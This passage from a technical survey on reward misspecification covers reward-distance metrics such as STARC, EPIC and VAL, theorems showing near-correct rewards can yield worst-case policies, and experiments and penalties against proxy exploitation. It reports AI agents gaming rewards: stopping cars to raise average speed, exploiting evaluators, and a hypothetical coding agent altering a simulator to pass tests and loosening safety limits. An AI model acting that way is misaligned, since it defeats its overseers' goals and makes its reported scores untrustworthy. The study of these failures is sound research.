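|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.876 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.873 |

With the L2 norm, which EPIC and DARD originally used, VAL did clearly better than both. It beat the EPIC form in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms, and did best with the L1 norm for both steps. Normalising was essential, because without it no measure had a correlation above 0.333.

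However, the choice of norm mattered about as much as the theory. All 36 VAL variants that normalise are sound and complete, but their correlations ranged from 0.707 to 0.873, and 15 of them did worse than the original EPIC. The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a measure that isn't a STARC metric, since it doesn't remove redistribution. It did well only with norms that give impossible transitions no weight, and Skalse and colleagues suggest that ignoring those transitions may have much the same effect as removing redistribution.

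The design of the experiment also favoured VAL. The random rewards were just as large on impossible transitions as on possible ones, so EPIC mostly averaged over irrelevant values. A handwritten reward usually treats similar transitions alike, which would make EPIC's averages less noisy. The experiment also measured the regret of optimal policies, averaged over both directions (maximising the first reward and judging by the second, and the reverse), whereas the theorems are about the worst pair of policies. The correlations therefore support STARC as a practical predictor but do not test its guarantee.

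A smaller experiment used the Reacher robot arm. Its states are continuous, so a neural network estimated the values in VAL, and random samples replaced the exact sums. The distances here are not halved, so they run from 0 to 2.

| Reward compared with the true reward | Estimated distance | Exact or expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0.90 | 0 |
| True reward plus a less important second target | 1.26 | small |
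| Random reward | 1.38 | about 1.41 |
| True reward with its sign reversed | 1.71 | 2 |

The estimates are in the right order, but their values are far off. Skalse and colleagues attribute the 0.90 to noise, which they say can only increase an estimated distance, but that can't be the whole explanation because the estimate for the reversed reward is too low. Separate noise in each canonical reward would explain both errors, since it makes any two rewards look less related and so moves every estimated distance towards 1.41. Estimates like these may be good enough to rank candidate rewards, but nobody could use them to certify that a reward is within a safe distance, because even an equivalent reward appears to be 0.90 away.

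### How complete is the answer?

Skalse and colleagues conclude that they have given "essentially a complete answer" to the question of how to measure the distance between rewards. A 2025 summary of their work limits this claim to one informative way of formalising similarity. The claim is justified for a known, finite environment and their definition of regret, because any other measure with the same guarantees must agree with theirs up to constant factors, but it is much weaker outside those conditions.

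The guarantee applies to one environment at a time. Two rewards that differ only in their penalty for lava have a STARC distance of zero in Alice's lava-free tests, but they may be far apart in an environment with lava. Skalse and colleagues do not consider this a meaningful limitation, because one can compute the distance with transitions from the deployment environment, and VAL needs only samples of them. But a designer like Alice does not know what the deployment environment will contain. Distances that remove only shaping and scaling, as EPIC does, avoid this dependence on the environment, but Skalse and colleagues prove that none of them is sound.

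The constants *U* and *L* also depend on the environment, and the proofs show that they exist but don't give useful values. If the agent's actions barely affect where it goes, the polytope is very thin in some directions and *U* and *L* can be far apart. So someone who measures a distance of 0.05 can't tell whether the agent might lose 5% of the range or all of it.

Even a known percentage could be misleading, because the range includes disasters. Suppose the yard contains a lava pit with a true reward of −1,000. A guarantee that the robot loses at most 1% of the range would then allow a loss of about 10. That is six times the difference between the dirt path and the lawn, so the robot could make every ordinary choice wrongly and still stay within the guarantee.

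Both proofs also require finitely many states and actions. They use the fact that any two norms on a finite list of numbers agree up to a constant factor, which isn't generally true with infinitely many states. One can still estimate VAL in continuous environments, as in Reacher, but the theorems don't cover those estimates.

Nyanhongo and colleagues object to the amount of computation VAL requires. Comparing rewards directly is supposed to avoid training a policy, but VAL needs a policy's value in every state, and they note that computing this can take about as much work as finding an optimal policy. They also describe STARC's advantage over EPIC and DARD in the random environments as marginal. In VAL's defence, its policy stays fixed, so estimating the policy's value doesn't require searching for behaviour that exploits the reward.

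### Is the worst pair of policies the right standard?

Because STARC is complete, it can assign a positive distance to two rewards that have the same best policy. The robot that may clean any of three rooms has the same best policy whether the kitchen is worth 1 or 3, but the STARC distance between those two rewards is positive because they differ on partial cleaning. A large STARC distance means that some harmful switch between policies exists, but training may never make it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that repeatedly rewriting reward code produced better policies without bringing the code closer to the reference reward, at least as measured by EPIC.

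Skalse and colleagues call their definition of regret fairly strong and suggest looking for more permissive ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) ranks several measures by strictness. The weakest, best-response distance, counts only the true reward lost by choosing the action that looks best under the estimated reward. It would treat the two cleaning rewards as identical. A stricter measure compares the choices of noisily rational agents, and the strictest require the whole reward to match.

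There is also demand for stricter measures than STARC, ones that would cover every environment at once. The obvious starting point is to treat rewards as equivalent if they differ only by shaping and scaling, but the two rewards for driving from the depot show that this is too narrow. They order policies alike everywhere, yet neither change turns one into the other. (This doesn't contradict Ng, Harada and Russell, whose theorem concerns changes that must be harmless whatever the original reward is.)

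As of 2025, several of the mathematical questions behind such measures were still open:

- Exactly which pairs of rewards have the same policy ordering under every transition function?
- Which pairs have the same optimal policies under every transition function, and can a computer check this efficiently?
- Is there a simpler description of the rewards that share their optimal policies in one given environment?
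- Can the answers be turned into distances, as STARC does for policy orderings in one environment?

Skalse and colleagues also want to extend the theory to environments with several agents, where the best action can depend on what the others do.

### Using a distance without the true reward

Computing any distance in this family requires the true reward, so Yu and colleagues recommend these metrics for datasets that contain true rewards, which in practice means benchmarks.

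It may be possible to prove a bound on the distance without knowing the true reward. VAL has an explicit formula, so a theorem can bound how far a learned reward may end up from the true one, given assumptions about the data. Skalse and Abate use STARC this way to analyse learning from demonstrations. A useful bound would also have to include how many demonstrations or comparisons a method needs, but much of the existing theory assumes unlimited data.

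A proven limit would also show how far an agent can safely optimise. Suppose the true reward's arrow is known to lie within 10 degrees of the specified one. A policy change within 80 degrees of the specified arrow is then at most 90 degrees from the true arrow, so it can't lower the true return. Early in training, an agent can often move almost straight along the specified arrow. When it reaches a side of the polytope, it has to turn, and further gains in specified return may come from moving nearly sideways. If its new direction is more than 80 degrees from the specified arrow, the limit no longer rules out a loss of true return, and the cautious choice is to stop training.

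## How bad can the outcome be when the specified reward is almost right?

An agent that maximises an almost correct reward can end up with the worst policy available. The simplest way to construct such a case is to get a single state wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, describe a railway junction where an agent sets two switches as two trains approach:

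| Setting of the switches | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The agent agrees with people about three of the four settings but still chooses the crash. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, and an agent whose reward is right about 1,023 of them can still choose a crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if people give no state the maximum value of 1, a wrong reward for one state is enough to rank the worst state above all others. If people give some states a value of 1, the reward usually has to be wrong about all of those too, because otherwise the worst state could only tie with them.

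This proves that such rewards exist, but it doesn't show how likely a designer is to write one. Two other constructions start from mistakes that designers plausibly make: leaving out something people value, and rewarding a step towards a goal as if it were the goal.

### Leaving out something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot that changes the world on a person's behalf. The world has *L* attributes, and the person's utility, which serves as the true reward, rises with each of them. The specified reward rises with each attribute it includes, but it omits at least one. Resources are limited, so the robot can't raise every attribute at once. The model represents this limit with a cost function *C* that rises with every attribute, and only states *s* with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 are possible. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

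If the robot settles in a final state, every attribute that the specified reward omits is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the reward includes.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers choose to reward only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with high diversity and well-being, and no attribute can fall below zero:

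| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Specified reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The reward works well for the first half of the process, and the system reaches the best possible state. It then leaves that state because its reward is still rising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that every choice of two attributes eventually leaves the designers worse off than at the start.

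The loss in this example is modest. Their main theorem says when it has no limit, and it needs two conditions:

- For every utility level *u*, the possible states with a utility of at least *u* form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad.
- The floor of some omitted attribute is low enough.

Under these conditions, maximising any incomplete reward eventually pushes the true utility below any given level. Conversely, if the first condition fails, there is an incomplete reward that the robot can maximise without this happening, however low the floors are.

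We can see why with two attributes, *x* and *y*. A robot can trade one for the other as long as *x* + *y* ≤ 0, and it is rewarded only for *x*. If the true utility is −e^−*x* − e^−*y*, each extra unit of an attribute is worth less than the one before. The utility starts at −2, when *x* = *y* = 0, falls to −148 after the robot has traded away five units of *y*, and falls below −22,000 after ten. If *y* can't go below −1, however, the utility falls only to −3.1. And if the true utility is simply *x* + *y*, the first condition fails and the trade never lowers the utility, however long it continues.

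Diminishing returns are common, so the first condition is plausible for many human goals. But the theorem also assumes that the specified reward keeps rising with the attributes it includes, so it doesn't cover a reward with a target, such as "keep revenue at 5". The model's cost function rules out attributes that support each other. If a factory's output depended on its workers' health, damaging their health would not free resources for more output. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) concludes from arguments of this kind that severe harm is a plausible default for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation. That conclusion holds only if real goals and resources behave like those in the model, which no theorem can establish.

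Another objection is that the model covers only rewards that ignore some attributes completely. Cross and colleagues report that Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, considers the model insightful but too narrow for this reason. A reward might instead depend on every attribute, but in a simpler way than human values do. Cross and colleagues followed this suggestion and found a condition under which catastrophic rewards of that kind also exist.

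Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to make the robot keep all omitted attributes constant. Any gain in a suitable specified reward then raises true utility by the same amount. But the robot would have to protect attributes that nobody has listed for it.

The second remedy is to let the person revise the reward at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This is useless against a robot that might destroy any amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, and the only safe choice is then to switch it off immediately. So they assume an efficient robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only as far as its gains require. The person should then reward the attributes with the highest sensitivity, defined as the utility gained per unit of resource:

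$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement start with a sensitivity of 0.5, compared with 0.07 for diversity and well-being. The designers therefore picked the right two attributes, but they were wrong to leave the reward unchanged once all four sensitivities were equal. Small steps in the right direction are certain to help if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how often the person intervenes, and does not obstruct the person's revisions.

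Neither remedy alone is guaranteed to reach the best state, but combining them is if utility is concave and the cost function is convex. In the combined method, the person rewards the most and least sensitive attributes at each step, and the robot keeps the others constant.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Leaving out an attribute entirely is a large error in one part of the reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that a much smaller error can also lead to the worst possible policy. Their environment has three states and two actions:

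| State | True reward | "Move" leads to | "Stay" leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | The means with probability ε, otherwise the common state | The common state |
| Means | −1 | The end | The means |
| End | *M* | The common state | The common state |

The agent must pass through the means state, which gives a small negative reward, to reach the end state, which gives the large reward. It can't stay in the end state, and returning takes a long time if ε is small. Policies are ranked by their long-run average reward per step.

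Let *M* = 20 and ε = 0.02. An agent that always moves spends an average of 50 steps in the common state, then one at the means and one at the end. It earns 19 in 52 steps, or 0.37 per step, which is the best average any policy can achieve. The worst is −1, which an agent gets by going to the means and staying there.

Now suppose the specified reward is correct except that it gives 1 for the means instead of −1. The full cycle earns 21 in 52 steps, or 0.40 per step, while staying at the means earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays at the means forever. The true rewards, (0, −1, 20), and the specified rewards, (0, 1, 20), have an alignment of 0.995.

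Marklund and colleagues attribute errors like this to confusing a state's reward with its value, which is how much better the agent's long-run prospects are if it starts in that state. The means has a low reward but a high value, because the end comes next. They say that a specified reward *r̂* conflates the two to degree β if, after rescaling and adding a constant,

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V$$

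where *r* is the true reward and *V* the value under the best policy. With the numbers above, and the value of the common state set to zero:

| State | True reward | Value | Specified reward with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 18.27 | 0.93 |
| End | 20 | 19.63 | 19.96 |

Even a mixture of 90% reward and 10% value makes staying at the means the best policy. The switch happens at β = 0.072 here, and at roughly ε + 1/*M* in general. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, produces the worst policy when *M* is large enough and ε small enough.

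The geometry behind STARC also explains this sensitivity. Here each policy is a point that shows the share of time the agent spends in each of the three states, and the points the agent can reach form a very flat triangle. Two of its corners are the policies of staying in the common state and staying at the means. The third is the policy of always moving. Under it, the agent spends only 2% of its time at the end, so this corner lies just above the line between the other two.

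The true reward's arrow points almost straight up, towards the end, so the best policy is the top corner. Because the triangle is so flat, tilting the arrow slightly changes which corner is furthest along it. With *M* = 20 and ε = 0.02, a tilt of 3.4 degrees towards the means is enough to change the best corner, and the specified reward of 1 for the means tilts the arrow by 5 degrees.

This is consistent with the soundness of STARC metrics, which guarantees that the loss, as a fraction of the range of achievable reward, is at most the distance times a constant *U* that depends on the environment. (STARC uses discounted returns, but the same geometry applies to long-run averages.) Here a tilt of 5 degrees corresponds to a distance of about 0.04 on the scale from 0 to 1, yet the agent loses the whole range, so *U* must be at least 23. If *M* is 2,000 and ε is 0.0002, a reward of 1 for the means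 tilts the arrow by only 0.05 degrees and the loss is still total, so *U* must be at least 2,300.

STARC's guarantee fixes the environment and then lets the error shrink. In the environment with *M* = 20 and ε = 0.02, a β below 0.072 causes no loss. Marklund and colleagues instead fix the error and then choose an environment in which it is disastrous. Both results are correct. To tell which one applies, a designer needs to know not only that the specified reward is close to the true one, but also something about the environment, such as how long the agent needs to return to the states that matter most.

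A limit based on the largest error in any state also holds, but it offers little reassurance. The specified reward is wrong by at most 2, so the agent can lose at most 4 in average reward. It actually loses 1.37, which is small compared with the reward of 20 at the end but is the most it could have lost.

### How comparisons produce this error

A common way of learning rewards from comparisons can create exactly this confusion. The learning algorithm assumes that people judge a short clip by the rewards in it. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also consider what the clip is likely to lead to, so that they judge it by

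$$r(s_0) + r(s_1) + \dots + r(s_{T-1}) + V(s_T)$$

where the last term is the value of the final state. Suppose each comparison shows two single steps from the same starting state. The reward of the starting state cancels, and the person's choice depends only on the values of the two states that follow. The algorithm uses the logistic choice model, which attributes this difference to reward. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, which means β = 1.

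In the three-state environment, the learned reward for the means would then be 18.27, and an agent could collect it at every step. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for every ε between 0 and 1, this reward produces the worst policy if *M* exceeds a threshold, about 1.02 when ε is 0.02. Longer clips contain more actual rewards, so the learned reward becomes a mixture of reward and value, which can be just as harmful.

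Potential shaping subtracts reward when the agent leaves a promising state, but a reward that equals the state's value does not, so the agent can collect it repeatedly.

Marklund and colleagues point to a 2018 experiment in which agents learned to play Atari games from rewards based on human feedback. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, it moved left and right below a suspect's window instead of jumping up to catch the suspect. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. Curing the patient would end these rewards, so the therapist might never move on to longer exercises.

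Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem only for the three-state environment, and they acknowledge that real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They expect trouble wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some unrewarding states that lead to them are easy to revisit. Something must also keep the designer from intervening. An agent that sits on a ladder is easy to notice and correct, although the corrected reward may overvalue some other means to the goal. This mechanism is mainly a risk for agents that act over many steps, because an agent whose whole task is to write one response has no state to return to.

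### How much information does a safe reward need?

In the three-state environment, a designer who understood the problem could fix it by changing one number. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that this kind of repair usually can't succeed in a complex environment with a highly capable agent, because there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance.

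The analysis concerns consequentialist objectives, which depend only on the outcome and not on the actions that produced it. The designer first fixes the specified reward *r̂*. The agent then learns perfectly how its environment works and chooses the policy that maximises *r̂*. True rewards lie between −1 and 1.

They define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance:

- The contemporary value *V*₀ is the best expected true reward of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
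- The primordial value *V̄* is the best expected true reward when a fully capable agent maximises a reward function that carries no information about the true one. Such an agent rearranges the world to suit an arbitrary goal.

They assume that *V̄* is close to zero and *V*₀ is well above it. An outcome is catastrophic if the true reward is expected to fall below a threshold *V*† between the two. A catastrophic agent therefore does worse than one that knows nothing, but not necessarily as badly as possible.

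The theorem gives the least information that *r̂* must contain about the true reward *r*\* if the agent is to reach the threshold:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\;D\big(V^\dagger\,\big\|\,\bar V+\bar\sigma/2\big)$$

The left-hand side is the mutual information in bits, which is at most the length of any fixed-size message from which the agent could construct *r̂*. σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward that goes with the primordial value. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probabilities are. The factor *p* describes attainability. For each outcome, the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring it about is averaged over the environments the agent might face, and *p* is the largest of these averages.

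The two factors multiply because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. If the agent probably can't produce the safe outcome ranked first, the reward must also rank safe outcomes second, third, and so on, for about 1/*p* places.

For example, let *V*† be 0.5 and *V̄* + σ̄/2 be 0.001. The divergence is then about 4 bits. If each outcome has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the reward must contain at least 4 million bits of information about what the designer wants. A comparison between two options provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million comparisons.

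Marklund and colleagues suggest that a sufficient list of outcomes might be far longer. In their example, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid, and its reward depends on the number of power outages and passed tests. The agent might reduce outages by loosening the safety limits that shut equipment down, and pass the tests by altering the simulator. An outcome is the complete record of what happens, which might take terabytes to specify, and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

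That estimate may be too high, because the formula counts the bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to describe it completely. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about ten bits are enough to find one. The divergence reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are extremely rare.

A more basic objection is that the theorem treats the rewards of different outcomes as independent. Learning that one blackout is bad would then reveal nothing about the next one, which makes any specification look expensive. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known classes, all members of a class have the same reward, and the classes are independent of one another. They argue that the bound stays large because similar outcomes tend to be equally hard to attain. But suppose everything in some broad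 class has the same reward, and the agent can reach that class in almost any environment. Then *p* is close to 1, and with the numbers above the bound falls to about 4 bits. (The theorem treats the classes as given, though, and drawing their boundaries may be the difficult part.)

Two further assumptions limit how far the theorem applies to actual systems. The theorem assumes that the reward never changes after the agent starts learning, whereas a developer could keep revising it, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy. It also assumes that the agent keeps maximising its reward when it acts, but developers often stop training early and deploy a model with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such a model is safe.

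They also prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' law. Suppose a penalty keeps the agent close to the best uninformed policies, and some of these policies are better than others. Then for any positive number of bits, however small, some specified reward within that limit and some penalty strength let the agent do better than *V*₀. They prove this using a reward made of a little true reward and a lot of independent noise, for which the first small amount of optimisation helps on average. The proof doesn't establish how large the improvement can be or how a developer could find the right amount of optimisation.

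### Nine imperfect rewards in simulation

These constructions suggest that the same reward can be helpful for a weak agent and harmful for a strong one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this with nine specified rewards in four simulated environments. They sorted the errors into three kinds:

- Misweighting: the reward includes the right considerations but gives some of them the wrong importance.
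- Ontological: the reward uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average speed instead of commute time.
- Scope: the reward measures the right thing in too small an area or over too short a time.

They trained agents with neural networks of different sizes on each reward, then measured how much true reward the agents earned. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

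| Environment | Error in the specified reward | Kind | Did true reward fall? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalised too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes penalised too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed in place of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
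| Covid policy | Health cost penalised too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Covid policy | Political cost ignored | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Atari Riverraid | Smooth movement given too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Atari Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size. In the clearest example, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway and earned reward for the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their own cars on the slip road. The many cars already on the motorway then drove faster, which raised the average speed, but the average commute time also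 rose because the stopped cars never arrived.

True reward fell in only one of the four cases with misweighted rewards, compared with three of the four ontological cases and the single case of a scope error. That fits the idea that a missing or substituted quantity is more dangerous than a wrong weight, but nine cases are too few to establish it. The Covid reward that ignored political cost most closely resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. With this reward, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, when there were few visible signs of infection. This kept hospital use and the average level of restrictions low but incurred a political cost.

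Other forms of capability besides network size also mattered. Finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward in the traffic simulation, and more testing for infections lowered it slightly in the Covid simulation. In Riverraid, when the specified reward gave smooth movement too little weight, longer training eventually lowered the true reward, although larger networks had not.

To check whether the specified rewards were simply poor, Pan and colleagues also measured their correlation with the true rewards over 30 runs per agent. The correlation was positive in every environment they examined except the traffic task that rewarded speed instead of commute time. It was usually lower for fully trained agents than for agents early in training, but still high. True reward could therefore fall even when it correlated strongly with the specified reward.

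Some of the harm depends on what counts as the true reward. In the glucose task, larger networks gave patients more insulin, which reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues classified this as a failure because they chose expected cost as the true reward, reasoning that a poorer patient might prefer the cheapest treatment. A patient who cared mainly about health would prefer the larger network.

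The sudden shifts are worrying because a developer who extrapolates from smaller agents would not predict them. Pan and colleagues tried to detect harmful policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector they tested did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

### What later work found

Research on language models partly supports this account. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) used an automatic evaluator to judge models' solutions. As in Pan's sudden shifts, visible exploitation of the evaluator appeared only above a certain model size, and only in models that also showed measurable signs of predicting what the evaluator would accept. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the three kinds of error as background and trains agents against a set of plausible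 rewards instead of one.

Other work shows that harm is not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarises a 2025 analysis of methods that use a reward model to select among a language model's responses. As selection becomes stronger, the true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that the true reward doesn't decline if the specified reward's errors are independent of it and very large errors are sufficiently rare. The errors in the constructions above are not independent of the true reward. For instance, the recommendation system's specified reward rises because the omitted attributes fall.

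An error in the reward can also do damage without changing which output is best. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that giving a bad output a middling score can slow training, because the model stays near that output for a while before it finds a better one. The worst-case constructions leave this out because they cover only agents that have already maximised their reward.

*SpecBench* (2026) provides the clearest evidence against Pan's trend. It gave coding agents a written specification and visible tests, then ran hidden tests on their code. Nearly all models did very well on the visible tests, but stronger models did better on the hidden ones, so the gap between the two scores shrank as general capability rose, though it remained even for the strongest models.

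The difference may come from what the agents knew. Pan's agents learned only from the specified reward, so greater capability could only help them maximise it. A language model also reads the specification, and *SpecBench* attributes the smaller gap to stronger models being better at inferring what the specification and tests were meant to achieve. Greater capability can then help an agent understand the true goal as well as exploit the score.

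## Why does a reward that fits familiar behaviour fail when it is optimised?

A designer can check a specified reward only on behaviour that already exists, and optimisation changes that behaviour. If a rare action scores highly by mistake, the mistake does little harm while the action stays rare, but an agent that maximises the reward will take that action often.

Whether two rewards agree depends on whose behaviour is used to compare them. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable stand-in for short commutes as long as every car drives roughly as people do. People hardly ever stop on a slip road and stay there, so records of human driving contain almost no evidence about how the reward scores a car that does. *Correlated Proxies* found a clear positive correlation between average speed and the true reward for simulated human driving. Pan and colleagues did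 not find one when they compared whole runs of trained agents.

### Agreement under a reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* includes this dependence in its definition, which starts from a reference policy, such as human driving or a chatbot before reward training. The policy's visits, μ_ref(*s*, *a*), are the discounted share of time it spends taking action *a* in state *s*. These shares sum to 1, so weighting the rewards by them gives the policy's average reward per step, written *J* here. This average equals the usual return multiplied by 1 − γ.

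A specified reward is *r*-correlated with the true reward if *r* is positive and

$$r=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{R_{\text{spec}}-J_{\text{spec}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_{\text{spec}}}\cdot\frac{R_{\text{true}}-J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\right]$$

where σ_spec and σ_true are the standard deviations of the two rewards over the reference policy's visits. This is the Pearson correlation that EPIC uses, applied to the raw rewards with the reference policy's visits as the coverage distribution. Where the reference policy never goes, the two rewards may differ by any amount.

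The definition fits both handwritten and learned rewards. Designers usually have typical behaviour in mind when they write a reward, and developers usually train a reward model on responses from one language model. In all five of the paper's environments, the specified reward correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but an agent that maximised the specified reward got a much lower true return than the reference policy did.

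### How much true return can an agent lose?

The correlation limits the damage as long as the new policy's visits resemble the old ones. To see why, let *z*_spec and *z*_true be the two rewards after subtracting their means and dividing by their standard deviations, and let

$$e = z_{\text{spec}} - r\,z_{\text{true}}$$

Under the reference policy, *e* has a mean of zero and a variance of 1 + *r*² − 2*r*² = 1 − *r*². Under another policy π, its mean is

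$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[e]=\sum_{s,a}(\mu_\pi-\mu_{\text{ref}})\,e\;\le\;\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2},\qquad \chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{(\mu_\pi-\mu_{\text{ref}})^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}}$$

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz again, after multiplying and dividing each term by the square root of μ_ref. The quantity χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' visits. Substituting the definition of *e* and rearranging gives the guarantee:

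$$\frac{J_{\text{true}}(\pi)-J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{J_{\text{spec}}(\pi)-J_{\text{spec}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_{\text{spec}}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The true improvement is therefore at least the specified improvement minus a penalty, all divided by *r*. The penalty grows as the correlation weakens and as the agent's visits differ more from the reference policy's.

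Suppose a help desk handles each ticket in one of three ways. Each ticket is a separate one-step task, so a policy's visits are the shares of tickets it handles in each way.

| | Brief reply | Thorough reply | Closed unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share under the reference policy | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| True reward | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Specified reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The two rewards are identical except for the 1% of tickets that staff close unread. The averages are 0.46 for the true reward and 0.51 for the specified one, the standard deviations are 0.61 and 0.52, and the correlation is 0.62. A program now takes over the desk:

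| New policy (brief / thorough / unread) | Specified gain | √χ² | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% / 99% / 1% | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0% / 95.5% / 4.5% | 0.53 | 1.03 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 0% / 0% / 100% | 1.49 | 9.95 | −4.84 | −3.46 |

The program that closes everything has the highest specified return, but its penalty is very large because it always does something that staff did on only one ticket in a hundred. The policy in the middle row has the highest guaranteed gain. It closes more than four times as many tickets unread as the staff did, so even this policy exploits the error a little.

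The example also shows how much depends on rare events in the data. If staff had never closed a ticket unread, the correlation would be a perfect 1 and the formula would require no penalty at all. The only protection would then be the theorem's condition that the new policy never does anything the reference policy never did. (Mirage, the reward that looked perfect under expert behaviour, comes close to this case.)

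*Correlated Proxies* shows that dividing by *r* does not make a weak correlation an advantage. The specified gain, in standard deviations, cannot exceed √χ², so the guaranteed gain is at most (1 − √(1 − *r*²))/*r* times √χ². This factor is 0.35 for the help desk and falls to about *r*/2 for small *r*. The paper also proves that for any *r* below 1 there is an environment where some policy improves both returns but no policy has a positive guarantee. In such an environment, an agent that maximises the guaranteed gain will do no worse than the reference policy, but may do no better.

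### Penalising visits instead of actions

Dropping the constants from the guarantee leaves an objective that an agent can maximise in training:

$$J_{\text{spec}}(\pi)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2},\qquad \lambda=\sigma_{\text{spec}}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

Chatbot developers already use a similar penalty, but it normally measures the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, while χ² averages the ratio itself, minus 1. If the trained chatbot gives a response a thousand times as often as before, that response counts as 6.9 in the KL average and 999 in the χ² average.

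When actions have lasting effects, it matters whether the penalty is based on the policy's actions or on the states it visits. In the blood-glucose simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. *Correlated Proxies* proves that almost every penalty based on action probabilities fails to guarantee an improvement in general. For a chatbot that writes a single response to each prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

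The paper tested both kinds. These are median true returns over five training runs, each with the best penalty strength for that method (higher is better):

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visits | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Covid policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
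| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

(In the glucose task, health is the true reward here and cost the specified one, the reverse of Pan and colleagues' choice.)

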